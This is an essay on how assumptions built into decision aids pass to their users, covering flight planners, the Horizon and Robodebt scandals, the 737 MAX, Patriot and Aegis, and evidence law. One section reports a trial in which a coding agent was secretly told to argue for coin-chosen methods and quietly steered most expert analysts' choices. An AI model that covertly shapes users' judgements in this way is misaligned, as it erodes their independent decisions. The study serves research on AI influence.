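Norman wanted system images that convey the designer's model accurately. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a review of research on what software users know, describes designers' similar aim of getting users to build a mental model that fits what they must do to operate the system. That is the right aim for a refrigerator, but a decision aid also contains a model of something outside itself, such as the weather or a patient. If that model leaves something out, the people who have learned the system best are likely to overlook it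 too.

Before anyone uses a system, its designers decide which variables count. They also choose the categories. A mammography program, for example, may have one symbol for calcifications, another for soft-tissue lesions and none for anything else. They set the goal, such as the shortest flight time, which implies a judgement about how much delay a safer route is worth. They assume normal conditions, under which the program's rules hold. They also give the user a role, such as answering the program's questions or approving its result.

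The system image shows few of the designers' assumptions. If a screen lists fuel, distance and time for two routes, the user is likely to compare the routes on those measures. Nobody considers an option that the program can't represent. The user can check the inputs and arithmetic and find both correct without testing the designers' assumptions, so a faulty assumption can go unnoticed in every case the system handles.

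### A route planner that takes the forecast as certain

Suppose an airliner is approaching a line of storms, and the forecast shows a gap that will still be open when the plane arrives. The flight takes 120 minutes through the gap and 132 minutes around the storms. If the plane heads for the gap and the gap closes, it has to turn back and go around, and the flight takes 180 minutes. The pilot could also fly to a point from which both routes are still possible and choose there, with more recent radar. The flight then takes 124 minutes if the gap stays open and 140 if it closes.

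| | Gap stays open | Gap closes | Average, if the chance of closing is 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Through the gap** | 120 | 180 | 135 |
| **Around the storms** | 132 | 132 | 132 |
| **Choose later** | 124 | 140 | 128 |

A planner that treats the forecast as certain uses only the first column of figures, so it ranks the route through the gap first. With a one-in-four chance that the gap closes, that route is the slowest of the three on average. It is the fastest on average only if the chance of closure is below about 9%.

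The missing probability also makes the best option look pointless. Choosing later adds four minutes but provides information. A program that treats the forecast as certain gives that information no value, so it always ranks choosing later as four minutes worse. A planner that can draw only fixed routes would not show the option at all.

A pilot who checks this planner's output will find the distances, winds and fuel figures correct, but the screen doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is. Pilots know that forecasts can be wrong, so one might expect them to allow for that uncertainty themselves.

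### Pilots, technicians and factory planners

Layton, Smith and McCoy tested that expectation in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (1994). Thirty airline pilots replanned flights around bad weather with one of three versions of a planning tool. In the simplest version, pilots sketched their own routes and the computer calculated the consequences. Another version also let them request the best route within limits they set, such as how much turbulence they would accept. The most automated version proposed a route unprompted.

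In one scenario, the computer's proposal was poor because its model did not account for uncertainty in the weather forecast. Pilots who received the proposal automatically were more likely to choose it than pilots who had to sketch routes themselves. Only about ten pilots used each version, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Layton and colleagues also recorded the pilots thinking aloud. The recordings suggest that an early proposal influenced how pilots judged the weather, as well as which route they picked. A pilot who starts from a route through a gap looks at the storms with that gap in mind. This effect is hard to distinguish from anchoring on an answer, and the two probably occur together. But the pilots who had to sketch a route could also see its uncertain surroundings, and no ranking made the uncertainty look irrelevant.

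In Roth, Bennett and Woods's *Human Interaction with an "Intelligent" Machine* (1987), the questionable assumption was about the person's role. Technicians used an expert system, a program built from specialists' rules, to find faults in electromechanical equipment. Its designers expected the program to do the reasoning, while the technician answered its questions, carried out the tests it requested and accepted or rejected its conclusion.

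The work often left this path because technicians misread a question or mistyped an answer, or because the equipment was in a condition that the designers had not foreseen. The program then kept asking questions that didn't help find the fault. Technicians who kept to the passive role went along with it, while those who formed their own idea of the fault, and of what the program's questions were meant to establish, could redirect it. The active technicians did better, though they may have been more skilled to begin with, since nobody assigned them to be active. Even so, the program depended on a skill that its designers had left out of the technician's job.

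A decision aid can shape how its users see a problem even when it leaves every decision to them. A "what-if" model, such as a spreadsheet that shows the cost of any plan the user types in, makes no recommendations. *User Perceptions of Decision Support Effectiveness* (Davis and Kottemann, 1994) studied these models with people who planned production for a simulated factory. The tool did not improve their results, but they believed it did. They also had almost no preference between the tool and a formula that would have saved them a great deal of money.

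Davis and Kottemann, with William Remus, attributed such beliefs to an illusion of control. The term comes from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who found that people wanted far more money to give up a lottery ticket they had picked themselves than one someone had handed them. A what-if model may encourage the illusion because it responds to every change the planner makes. The planner changes the plan and sees the cost fall, but that cost holds only for the demand the planner entered, and the planner has no control over real demand.

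### Does it help to learn the designers' logic?

If people inherit assumptions because they can't see them, teaching them how the system works inside could help. *Mental Models and Dynamic Decision Making in a Simulation of Welfare Reform* (Andersen, Maxwell and colleagues, 1994) tested whether this improves decisions. Fifty-three students at the University at Albany, mostly master's candidates in public administration and social welfare, each managed a simulated county's welfare reform for 20 simulated years. They tried to keep down the combined cost of benefits and job training, with a bonus for each person who left welfare.

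The researchers compared "design logic", a detailed understanding of causes and feedback, with "operator logic", simple rules for running the system. They randomly assigned each student to one of three kinds of training. Some students studied diagrams of the simulation's feedback loops. Others saw graphs of how the county would develop under each of five strategies. The rest got a summary table of results for the same five strategies, with rules of thumb about their effects. Everyone then practised for 90 minutes before a single graded run. A score of 100 meant costs stayed at their starting level, and lower scores were better.

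| Training | Average cost score | Items of information opened | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Feedback diagrams** | 105.3 | 42 | 45 |
| **Graphs of five strategies** | 104.3 | 29 | 37 |
| **Rules of thumb** | 94.9 | 21 | 35 |

The students with rules of thumb did significantly better than both other groups. The differences in information and time were not statistically significant. Students who scored higher on a test of causal knowledge managed the county no better, but those who knew more about strategies finished with lower costs. Half of the students had earlier spent two days on a four-player version of the simulation, which did not help them. Andersen and colleagues call the results preliminary and the relations they found weak.

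The result is useful for training operators, but it can't show whether design logic helps people notice a bad assumption. The county existed only in the simulation, so the designers' model was correct by definition. The rules of thumb summarized the designers' own conclusions, and students did well by adopting them. A real county might have a recession that the model left out, and a student who knew only the rules would have little idea which of them still applied. The technicians in Roth and colleagues' study faced something closer to that situation, and understanding what the program was doing helped them. Operator logic may well be better for routine running and design logic for exceptions, though neither experiment compared the two under both conditions.

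### Fifty analysts and a coin

The built-in assumptions are harder to locate in a language model. Probably nobody at an AI company decided how its model should measure a farm's productivity. But training still inclines the model towards some answers to such questions, and an agent that does the analysis has to answer them. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

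In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in a randomised experiment. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what a policy changed, spent about an hour working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They had to judge a fictional farming cooperative's advisory service, which about 40% of the members had joined. The board wanted to extend the service if it raised productivity by roughly 3 to 4% and otherwise end it, but had not said what it meant by productivity.

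On the way to an estimate, each analyst had to make four choices of method. Both options were defensible each time. For every analyst and every choice, a virtual coin decided which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for that option. It could not invent data or conceal unfavourable results, and it could change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin. The figures for each choice appear in 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese press report:

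| Choice | Options | Analysts who chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| **Measure of productivity** | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| **Weighting** | Each farm counts equally, or larger producers count for more | 90% |
| **Comparison** | Changes before and after joining, or a direct comparison with statistical adjustment | 82% |
| **Farms covered** | Only the farms that joined, or all members | 81% |

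Overall, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If the agent had made no difference, their choices would have matched the coin half the time. If nobody reacted against the agent, 2 × 86 − 100, or 72%, of choices therefore depended on the coin (95% confidence interval 60 to 83%). In the other 28%, the analyst would have picked the same option whatever the agent favoured, and half of those choices matched the agent's by chance.

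Many analysts probably had no opinion for the agent to change. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), in 77% of the decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But having an opinion beforehand gave limited protection. In the 38 cases where the analyst had expressed a preference before the agent did, analysts switched 60% of the time if the agent disagreed and 6% if it agreed. One of them had spent more than 40 minutes reading the material and writing a detailed plan, then dropped two parts of it on the agent's recommendation.

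IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that neither experience, education, self-rated expertise nor distrust of AI reliably reduced the effect. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and almost a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis.

The researchers also tossed a coin to decide which final recommendation the agent would favour, but here the agent had much less direct influence. When it favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured ending the service. The estimated effect of 17 percentage points was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). By this stage the analysts had an estimate, and their recommendation depended largely on whether that estimate reached the board's threshold.

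However, the earlier choices had already changed that estimate. Suppose the service raises yield per hectare by 6% and operating costs per hectare by 5%. It easily passes the board's test if productivity is measured per hectare, but fails if it is measured by operating cost, because productivity then rises by only about 1%. In the trial, each choice could shift the estimate by several percentage points. Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service using only the options the agent had favoured on the four choices of method. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating, but it suggests that an agent's choices of method can settle a conclusion even if the agent never argues for it.

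The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, as KIberblick notes. Registration stops researchers from picking the analysis with the most striking result after seeing the data. The late registration hardly threatens the main finding, since no reasonable choice of analysis would turn 50% into 86%. It matters more for borderline results such as the effect on the recommendation. The trial also used a single task with synthetic data and an agent instructed to take sides. An agent that laid out both options would presumably have had less influence.

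Reviewers who didn't know who had used the agent found serious flaws in the work of six of the 11 analysts who did the task without it (55%), but only three of the 50 who used it (6%). That difference is unlikely to be chance, even with only 11 people in one group. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. But 新智元 describes the 11 as having chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or in how they work. Still, the comparison makes it hard to argue that the analysts who used the agent would have done better without it.

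### Influence without error

Neither option was wrong, so the analysts who followed the agent did not overrely on it in the usual sense of accepting incorrect advice. A reviewer looking only for mistakes would have passed most of their reports.

The analysts might not have chosen more wisely without the agent. The measure of productivity would then have depended on the habits of whichever analyst the cooperative hired, so the coin replaced one arbitrary influence with another. An independent expert adds a reason, suited to the client and the question, for choosing one measure over another. The trial casts doubt on how often the analysts had such a reason.

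After the task, the analysts explained, without access to the conversation, why they had chosen each option over the alternative. They remembered most of their decisions correctly. But 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any explanation. Fifty-two percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

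This doesn't establish the claim in press reports that the experts had not noticed the influence. The questions were about reasons, and someone who finds an argument convincing will naturally give it as their reason without saying where they heard it. A person who listens to a colleague, weighs the case and agrees can fairly call the decision their own. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts "were persuaded or went along". Even if they were persuaded, most heard only one side, because the agent rarely explained why a competent person might choose the other option. If the coin had landed differently, most of the analysts would have accepted the opposite case.

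The cooperative's board would have received a competent report with sensible written justifications and no sign that the choices had come from the agent. The analysts' confidence would not have revealed the agent's influence either. On a scale from 0 to 100, those who had followed the agent on all four choices rated their confidence at 71 on average, and the others at 73. In *AI advice and expert judgment*, a data scientist's comment on the trial, Turner (2026) concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. Turner adds that an analysis can look sound while depending on choices that its author barely considered.

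This part of the work may become harder to review as agents write better code. Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones (2026), in *AI is writing more research code*, report that agents scored 77 to 81% on a test their World Bank team uses to hire research assistants, but that the reasons for the agents' analytical decisions were unclear. They also cite econometric tasks on which agents that could run and revise their own code raised their share of correct results from 79 to 97%. Running code exposes programming mistakes, but it gives no error message when yield per hectare is the wrong measure for the client.

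### Many users, one set of assumptions

Analysts got different agents depending on the coin toss, but in ordinary use everyone gets much the same one. When the researchers ran the agent without telling it to favour anything, it chose the same combination of five options in 91% of runs.

Suppose many analysts study the same question and each has to make the four choices of method. If they all chose at random, two analysts would agree on all four about 6% of the time (1 in 16). If each instead follows the agent's default 86% of the time, independently on each choice, two analysts agree on a given choice about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²) and on all four about 33% of the time. More than half of the analysts then use the agent's default for all four choices.

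Readers normally take agreement between separate studies as a sign that the result doesn't depend on one researcher's methods. If the studies agree because they share a default, readers have learned much less than they think. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of this false consensus, and of AI safety reviews being less independent when the reviewers use the same model. A fault in the shared default would affect all the studies in the same direction, whereas the effects of separate analysts' different habits partly cancel out.

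A field gets closer to this as more people in it use the same agent. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 researchers in February and March 2026. Only 20% used coding agents regularly, although the share was 39% among economists. Of those users, 86% used Claude Code and 31% used Codex, the next most common tool. The researchers had signed up for a study that offered access to Claude, so the survey may overstate both adoption and Claude's share. As adoption spreads, a wider mix of products would reduce the risk only if their models tended to use different methods, which neither the survey nor the trial measured.

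### When deferring to a default makes sense

The analysts also had good reason to go along with the agent. The researchers had chosen the options so that a competent person could defend either. If the options are equally good, an analyst who spends ten minutes on each of four choices loses 40 minutes without improving the expected quality of the work. The agent had the data and gave honest reasons, and the analysts had no reason to suspect that a coin flip had decided its choices. Shared defaults can also be useful. If every study of farm advice measures yield per hectare, readers can compare results directly, which is one reason professions adopt conventions.

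But a convention deserves deference because people in the field have discussed it and know its weaknesses. A model's default may reflect such a convention or only what was common in its training data, and the user usually can't tell which. The analysts in the trial treated a random preference as if it were an established convention.

Two equally respectable methods can also put the estimate on opposite sides of the board's threshold, so choosing one decides the outcome. The agent could run all 16 combinations of the four choices in little more time than one, and the analyst could tell the board how many pass. If 15 do, it hardly matters whose default the analyst used. If eight do, the board, rather than the analyst or the agent, has to decide whether it wants more food from each hectare or more from each dollar.

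## Institutions that presume the program is right

The farming cooperative's board could have asked its analyst why the report measured yield per hectare. People who deal with a large organisation often have no such chance, because the organisation has made a program's output its official record. A clerk who believes the screen over a customer shows automation bias, and another clerk might believe the customer. But if the rules tell every clerk to start from the screen, the customer gets the same answer from both.

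The rules also let a debt reported by a program stand until the customer proves that the program made a mistake. But the error logs, test results and code that could prove this belong to the organisation or to the company that built the program. Many customers therefore give up or lose, and the organisation can count their cases as further evidence that the program works.

### The Post Office and Horizon

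Horizon is an accounting system that Fujitsu built and the British Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of the branches, and the Post Office held them liable for missing money. The system was designed on the assumption that the software recorded every transaction once and correctly. Under that assumption, if a branch held less cash than the total on the screen, somebody must have taken or lost the difference.

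The Post Office relied on these totals to demand repayment from subpostmasters and to prosecute them, which it could do without the police. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the 11 years before. The yearly average rose from about eight to more than fifty.

The increase should itself have raised doubts, since a faulty accounting system would produce more shortfalls, just as a better one would expose more thieves. Tracing the money would have helped to distinguish theft from system error, but the Post Office often made little attempt to do so. Fujitsu had more direct evidence, since its engineers kept a log of known errors and could change branch accounts remotely. In October 2010, days before the trial of the subpostmaster Seema Misra, Post Office lawyers received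 a report of a bug that put branch accounts out of balance. Her defence did not see the report, and she went to prison while pregnant.

In 1999 Parliament made such evidence harder to bring out under English law by repealing section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which had required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the computer was working properly. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, had decided in 1997 that the section "serves no useful purpose", as the Law Gazette recounts. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reports that the Post Office had argued for the change and that it took effect in 2000, the year the Horizon prosecutions began.

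Courts then fell back on a common-law presumption that "mechanical instruments were in order at the material time" unless there is evidence to the contrary. IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) quotes this wording from the Law Commission, which counted computers as mechanical instruments. A defendant can rebut the presumption, but Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that this requires evidence a person is unlikely to have without access to the system.

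The repeal of section 69 may have mattered less than the dates suggest, because the section was easy to satisfy. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were working. At Misra's trial the Post Office called a Fujitsu engineer to vouch for Horizon, whose testimony would probably have satisfied section 69 too. The Post Office also prosecuted people while the section was still in force, using figures from Capture, an earlier program from the 1990s. If those convictions were also wrong, section 69 did not prevent them.

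The courts and Parliament corrected the error after 555 claimants sued the Post Office together and obtained documents that individual defendants had not. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls and had done so. Parliament quashed most of the convictions by statute in May 2024. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Lord Beamish, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, telling the House of Lords in March 2026 that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money on its defence. He also said that it was opposing the first Capture appeal, although the government had agreed to compensate the Capture victims.

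### Robodebt

Australians on income support reported their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office held a figure for the whole year. From 2015 the government compared the two to look for overpayments, and from 2016 it automated most of the work. If a person did not supply detailed pay records, the system spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights, which assumes that people earn about the same all year.

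Suppose someone earned $26,000 in half a year and nothing in the other half, and claimed a benefit only while out of work. In this simplified example, the benefit is $550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150.

| | Real income per fortnight | Averaged income per fortnight | Benefit due on real income | Benefit due on averaged income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **13 fortnights in work** | $2,000 | $1,000 | No claim | No claim |
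| **13 fortnights out of work** | $0 | $1,000 | $550 | $125 |

The person correctly reported no income and was entitled to the 13 payments of $550, or $7,150, that they received. Averaging moves half of the year's earnings into the months without work, so the system calculates an overpayment of $425 a fortnight and a debt of $5,525, although the person owes nothing. The mistake is in the designer's model, which assumes a steady wage, something people who move on and off benefits are the least likely to have.

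The Department of Human Services sent out demands based on these calculations. Before automation, its staff had often asked employers for pay records when the figures didn't match. Under the new scheme, recipients had to find payslips, some of them several years old, or accept the average. Australian law still required the department to establish a debt, but its procedure shifted that burden to recipients without any legal presumption that the calculations were correct.

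The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023. It found that lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was not consistent with the legislation. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected debts based on averaging. Many recipients also complained that the figures were wrong.

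These warnings had little effect for years. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so one recipient's win did not help others, and the department neither appealed nor changed its practice. In 2018 an outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging was unlawful, and officials never had the advice finalised. The government conceded this in November 2019, after a recipient, Deanna Amato, challenged a debt in the Federal Court. The court later approved a class action settlement covering about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against some 433,000 people. The Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

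### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had a new program, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal surface at the tail. It acted on readings from a single sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing assumed that if MCAS acted wrongly, pilots would recognise a familiar kind of fault and counter it within seconds. US guidance for such assessments allowed about four seconds for pilots to respond.

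MCAS moved the tail surface by about a quarter of a degree per second, up to 2.5 degrees at a time, so a pilot who reacted in four seconds would face a change of about one degree, while one who took ten would face the full 2.5. The program could also start again after the pilot had corrected the change.

Boeing relied on the assumed pilot reaction when it rated the danger of an MCAS failure, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied on Boeing's assessment when it approved the aircraft. Airlines and pilots then relied on both, with little idea that MCAS existed. In a study of automation bias for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kahn and colleagues note that this may have breached Boeing's own principle of designing for what pilots have learned from training and experience.

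Boeing had evidence against the assumption years before the first crash. In 2020, the US House transportation committee reported that one of the company's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed after a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS, and an Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined both flights and an earlier Lion Air flight whose crew had landed safely. As Kahn and colleagues quote it, the NTSB found that the pilots' responses differed and "did not match the assumptions" behind Boeing's hazard ratings. It also found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the movement of the tail but not the sensor failure that caused it. The crews had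 to diagnose the problem amid several alarms, including a false warning that the plane was about to stall.

After the first crash, the FAA kept the original assumption and told pilots to use the existing procedure for a runaway tail surface while Boeing worked on new software. In December 2018, the agency estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It did not ground the plane until three days after the second crash.

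Kahn and colleagues present these accidents as a case of design that leads to automation bias, but the pilots fought MCAS rather than trusting it too much. Boeing's and the FAA's assessment was overconfident because it treated a prediction about pilots as a measurement taken under realistic conditions.

### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire at them. It classifies each one by its position, speed, electronic emissions and reply to an identification signal. The designers built it mainly for attacks that leave only seconds to decide, and they wrote its rules on the assumption that friendly aircraft would answer the signal and not look like missiles.

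In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. In a third incident, an American aircraft attacked a Patriot battery its pilot mistook for an enemy one. The Patriot operators had relied on the system's classifications. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, and Kahn and colleagues cite criticism that training stressed "rote drills" over judgement. In some of the incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target, so a legal duty of human oversight might have made no difference.

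The operators had reason to doubt the classifications, because there were many coalition aircraft in the air and the Iraqi air force hardly flew. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the identification signal had already performed poorly in exercises. The board thought the problem had never received enough support to be fixed permanently. Patriot's good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War may have made fixing it seem less urgent. There was also little time to correct the problem during combat, and the F/A-18 pilot died ten days after the Tornado's crew.

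The Navy's Aegis has similar functions and can also fire without human input, but the Navy uses it differently. Several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do this manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the identification equipment might be malfunctioning. Kahn and colleagues argue from this contrast that an organisation's doctrine and training can make its members more or less prone to automation bias, even if the technology is similar.

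The main counterexample is from 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a military aircraft descending towards them. They disregarded a machine that was right, which is the opposite of the mistake Patriot's operators made.

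It is plausible that doctrine shapes the bias, but this comparison is only moderate evidence for it. Ships and land batteries face different threats, and a few accidents over several decades can't show which policy is safer. The Navy manual also appeared three years after the Vincennes disaster, so it is weak evidence of what that crew had learned. Doubt about a machine also doesn't always lead to caution. The manual told sailors to assume that a contact was an enemy if they got no friendly reply and had little time left.

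### Bias, money and concealment

All four cases are well known because people died, went to prison or received false demands on a huge scale. Banks, airlines and tax offices treat a program's output as correct millions of times a day, usually without harm, and nobody holds an inquiry when the output is correct. The cases can therefore show how the presumption causes harm, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

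People also had motives to defend these programs. If the Post Office had admitted that Horizon was unreliable, it would have faced claims for compensation and doubts about the accounts of its whole network. The Australian government had counted Robodebt's expected savings in its budget. Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training, and the House committee found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed that training. Someone who knew the program's flaws could have defended it just as stubbornly for these reasons.

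One way to separate bias from motive is to ask whether an organisation also believes the program when the output is unwelcome. Patriot is the best evidence of bias by that test, because nobody in the Army gained from shooting down friendly aircraft. Robodebt is the weakest, since officials had legal advice that the method was unlawful. The evidence from Horizon is mixed. Jurors who knew nothing of the bugs may well have convicted because they trusted a computer, but trust in computers doesn't explain why lawyers failed to pass on a bug report. Kahn and colleagues describe Horizon as automation bias but also quote a researcher who calls it a scandal about "the gross failure of management".

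Bias and concealment can also reinforce each other. Under a presumption of reliability, a prosecutor may be able to hide a fault just by saying nothing, whereas a prosecutor who has to show that a system is reliable needs somebody to vouch for it, answer questions and risk a perjury charge for lying.

### When a presumption makes sense

The practical case for presuming that computers work is strong. Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, made it in the House of Lords in February 2026, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *All 5 Baroness Levitt contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*. She accepted that the presumption can be "an enormous obstacle for defendants". But criminal courts see computer evidence every day, including text messages, emails, medical records and printouts from the vehicle licensing agency. If prosecutors had to prove that every phone and database was working,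 Levitt said, the courts could come to a standstill. Even Thimbleby, a computer scientist who wants computers regulated, observes in *Law reform driven by understanding computers* that the presumption speeds up litigation by helping courts avoid technical examination.

Most computer evidence is correct, so presuming that it is will usually give the right result. But errors are more common among disputed outputs than among outputs in general. Suppose 10,000 branches each produce 12 monthly accounts a year, and the software creates a false shortfall in one account out of 10,000, or 12 a year. If thefts by subpostmasters cause eight real shortfalls a year, 12 of the 20 shortfalls, or 60%, are false, even though the software gets 99.99% of the accounts right. A court told only how rarely the software fails will badly overestimate the chance that the defendant is guilty.

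The presumption does most harm when the only evidence against the output is inside the system that produced it. A defendant who disputes a text message may have the original phone, and the recipient has another copy. A subpostmaster who disputed a Horizon balance might have some paper receipts, but Fujitsu held the full record of what the software had done.

Reformers have proposed several ways to limit the presumption. The simplest is to bring back section 69, as an amendment before the Lords in February 2026 would have done. Levitt's objection applies to that proposal and, if Capture is a guide, it might not protect defendants either. Levitt saw a better case for a rule limited to prosecutions that depend solely or mainly on a computer's output. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, proposed three tiers of scrutiny and moving the burden of proof to the prosecution.

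A second amendment, in March, was more selective. It would have abolished the presumption but admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. The court would have had to be satisfied that any other computer evidence was reliable. This largely answers the worry about a standstill, since few defendants have grounds to dispute the date on an email. But Baroness Kidron, who supported the amendment, pointed out in the same debate that a person who can't get proper access to a system may not be able to say what is wrong with it.

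In 2020 the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies in London published proposals to address that gap through disclosure. The party relying on a system would first hand over its record of known errors and show how it manages faults and changes. If those records revealed a problem, that party would have to show that the problem had not affected the evidence. The first step should take little effort for a well-run system, because a competent supplier already keeps such records. In Misra's case, the proposals would have required the Post Office to disclose the bug report, although it might not have complied.

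The government has moved slowly. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for evidence on the presumption. Supporters of the March 2026 amendment withdrew it after Levitt offered to act through court rules instead. On 1 May the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, approved a draft for ministers to discuss with the peers concerned. The minutes, *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026), also record a warning of "potentially severe consequences" if prosecutors had to prove in every case that a computer was working correctly.

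The draft concerns hearsay. It would help enforce an existing requirement about the accuracy of information that people enter into a computer, but it does not address whether the software then handles that information correctly. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, the next set of rules, omitted even this modest change and left the hearsay part as it was. Most of those rules took effect on 5 October. The presumption that let the Post Office rely on Horizon therefore still applied in English criminal courts that autumn.

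Other countries require more. In the March debate, recorded by Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot cited a letter from Levitt about their rules. In France, a party has to show that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered. Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. Arbuthnot added that criminal justice in these countries had not ground to a halt. This fairly answers the prediction of a standstill, but a short summary in a letter doesn't show how strictly courts apply the rules or how often they exclude evidence.

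American rule-makers are also undecided. The proposed federal Rule 707 would hold machine output offered without an expert to the same reliability standard as expert testimony. In its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026), the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules recommended no action on the rule for now. It has revised the text and plans to study it further, along with deepfakes.

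## The belief that machines are neutral

Many people assume that a computer in working order is also impartial, which goes further than a court does when it presumes that a computer had no fault. Robodebt's income averaging worked as its designers intended, but it still assigned false debts to people with irregular work. People use "neutral" to make at least four different claims, so whether such a program counts as neutral depends on which one they mean.

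### Four meanings of "neutral"

Someone who calls a machine neutral may mean that it has no motive, such as dislike of a person or hope of a bribe. They may mean that it treats the same input the same way at the start and end of a long shift. They may mean that it makes no systematic errors against a group, such as women. Or they may mean that it contains nobody's value judgements.

A program can treat the same input the same way every time and still fail every other test of neutrality. Suppose a lender's program refuses everyone who has moved house in the past two years. A thousand homeowners and a thousand renters apply, and 900 in each group would repay. If a tenth of those homeowners and half of those renters have moved recently, the program refuses 90 homeowners and 450 renters who would have repaid.

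| | Would repay | Refused anyway | Share wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Homeowners** | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| **Renters** | 900 | 450 | 50% |

Two applicants with the same record always get the same answer, yet the program wrongly refuses renters five times as often as other applicants. The rule also contains a value judgement, because somebody decided how many reliable customers the lender should turn away to avoid one bad loan. If the managers picked this rule because they wanted fewer renters, the program serves that aim even though it has no motives of its own.

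Language models may not even be consistent. They usually generate text partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer each time it is asked.

Any program that sorts people has to distinguish between them. In *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?*, Reinhardt calls this discrimination in a descriptive sense. Following the philosopher Deborah Hellman, Reinhardt argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, whether or not they feel demeaned. On this account, a lender can't rebut a renter's complaint by saying that software has no feelings about renters.

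### Why machines seem impartial

The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar described the machine heuristic in 2008. In Sundar's version for news, quoted by Waddell (2025), readers reason that a machine that chose a story "must be objective in its selection and free from ideological bias". They then rely on the label "chosen by a machine" instead of reading the story critically.

Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998), in *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, tested the effect of labelling advice as coming from an expert system. Their 84 participants thought that expert systems were more objective and rational than human advisers, even when both gave the same arguments. They also thought a problem was easier when the advice supposedly came from an expert system and appeared as if-then rules. People who believe an adviser is objective may still not follow its advice, and Dijkstra and colleagues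 conclude only that such beliefs can influence how people use expert systems.

The heuristic also affects what people do. *Machine Heuristic* (2019) describes an experiment in which 160 people made airline reservations with a machine agent or a human one. They were more willing to give their credit card details to the machine. Penn State reports that the tendency was much stronger among those who already believed machines are more trustworthy and secure than people. That fits the heuristic, but the researchers couldn't assign the belief, so people who hold it may differ in other ways.

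People who trust a booking program with their card number are right that it has no motive to steal the number, but they overlook the people who can get access to it. The company that runs the program stores the number, and a dishonest employee or a hacker may be able to read it there.

A later article with the same main title, *Machine heuristic* (2024), presents a seven-item scale for measuring how strongly a person holds the belief. The researchers first asked 270 people open-ended questions, then used surveys of 448 and 411 people to develop and check the scale. They also found six sets of labels that people apply to machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. Because fairness is only one of these, someone can rate machines highly for seeming competent without having a view on whether they are impartial.

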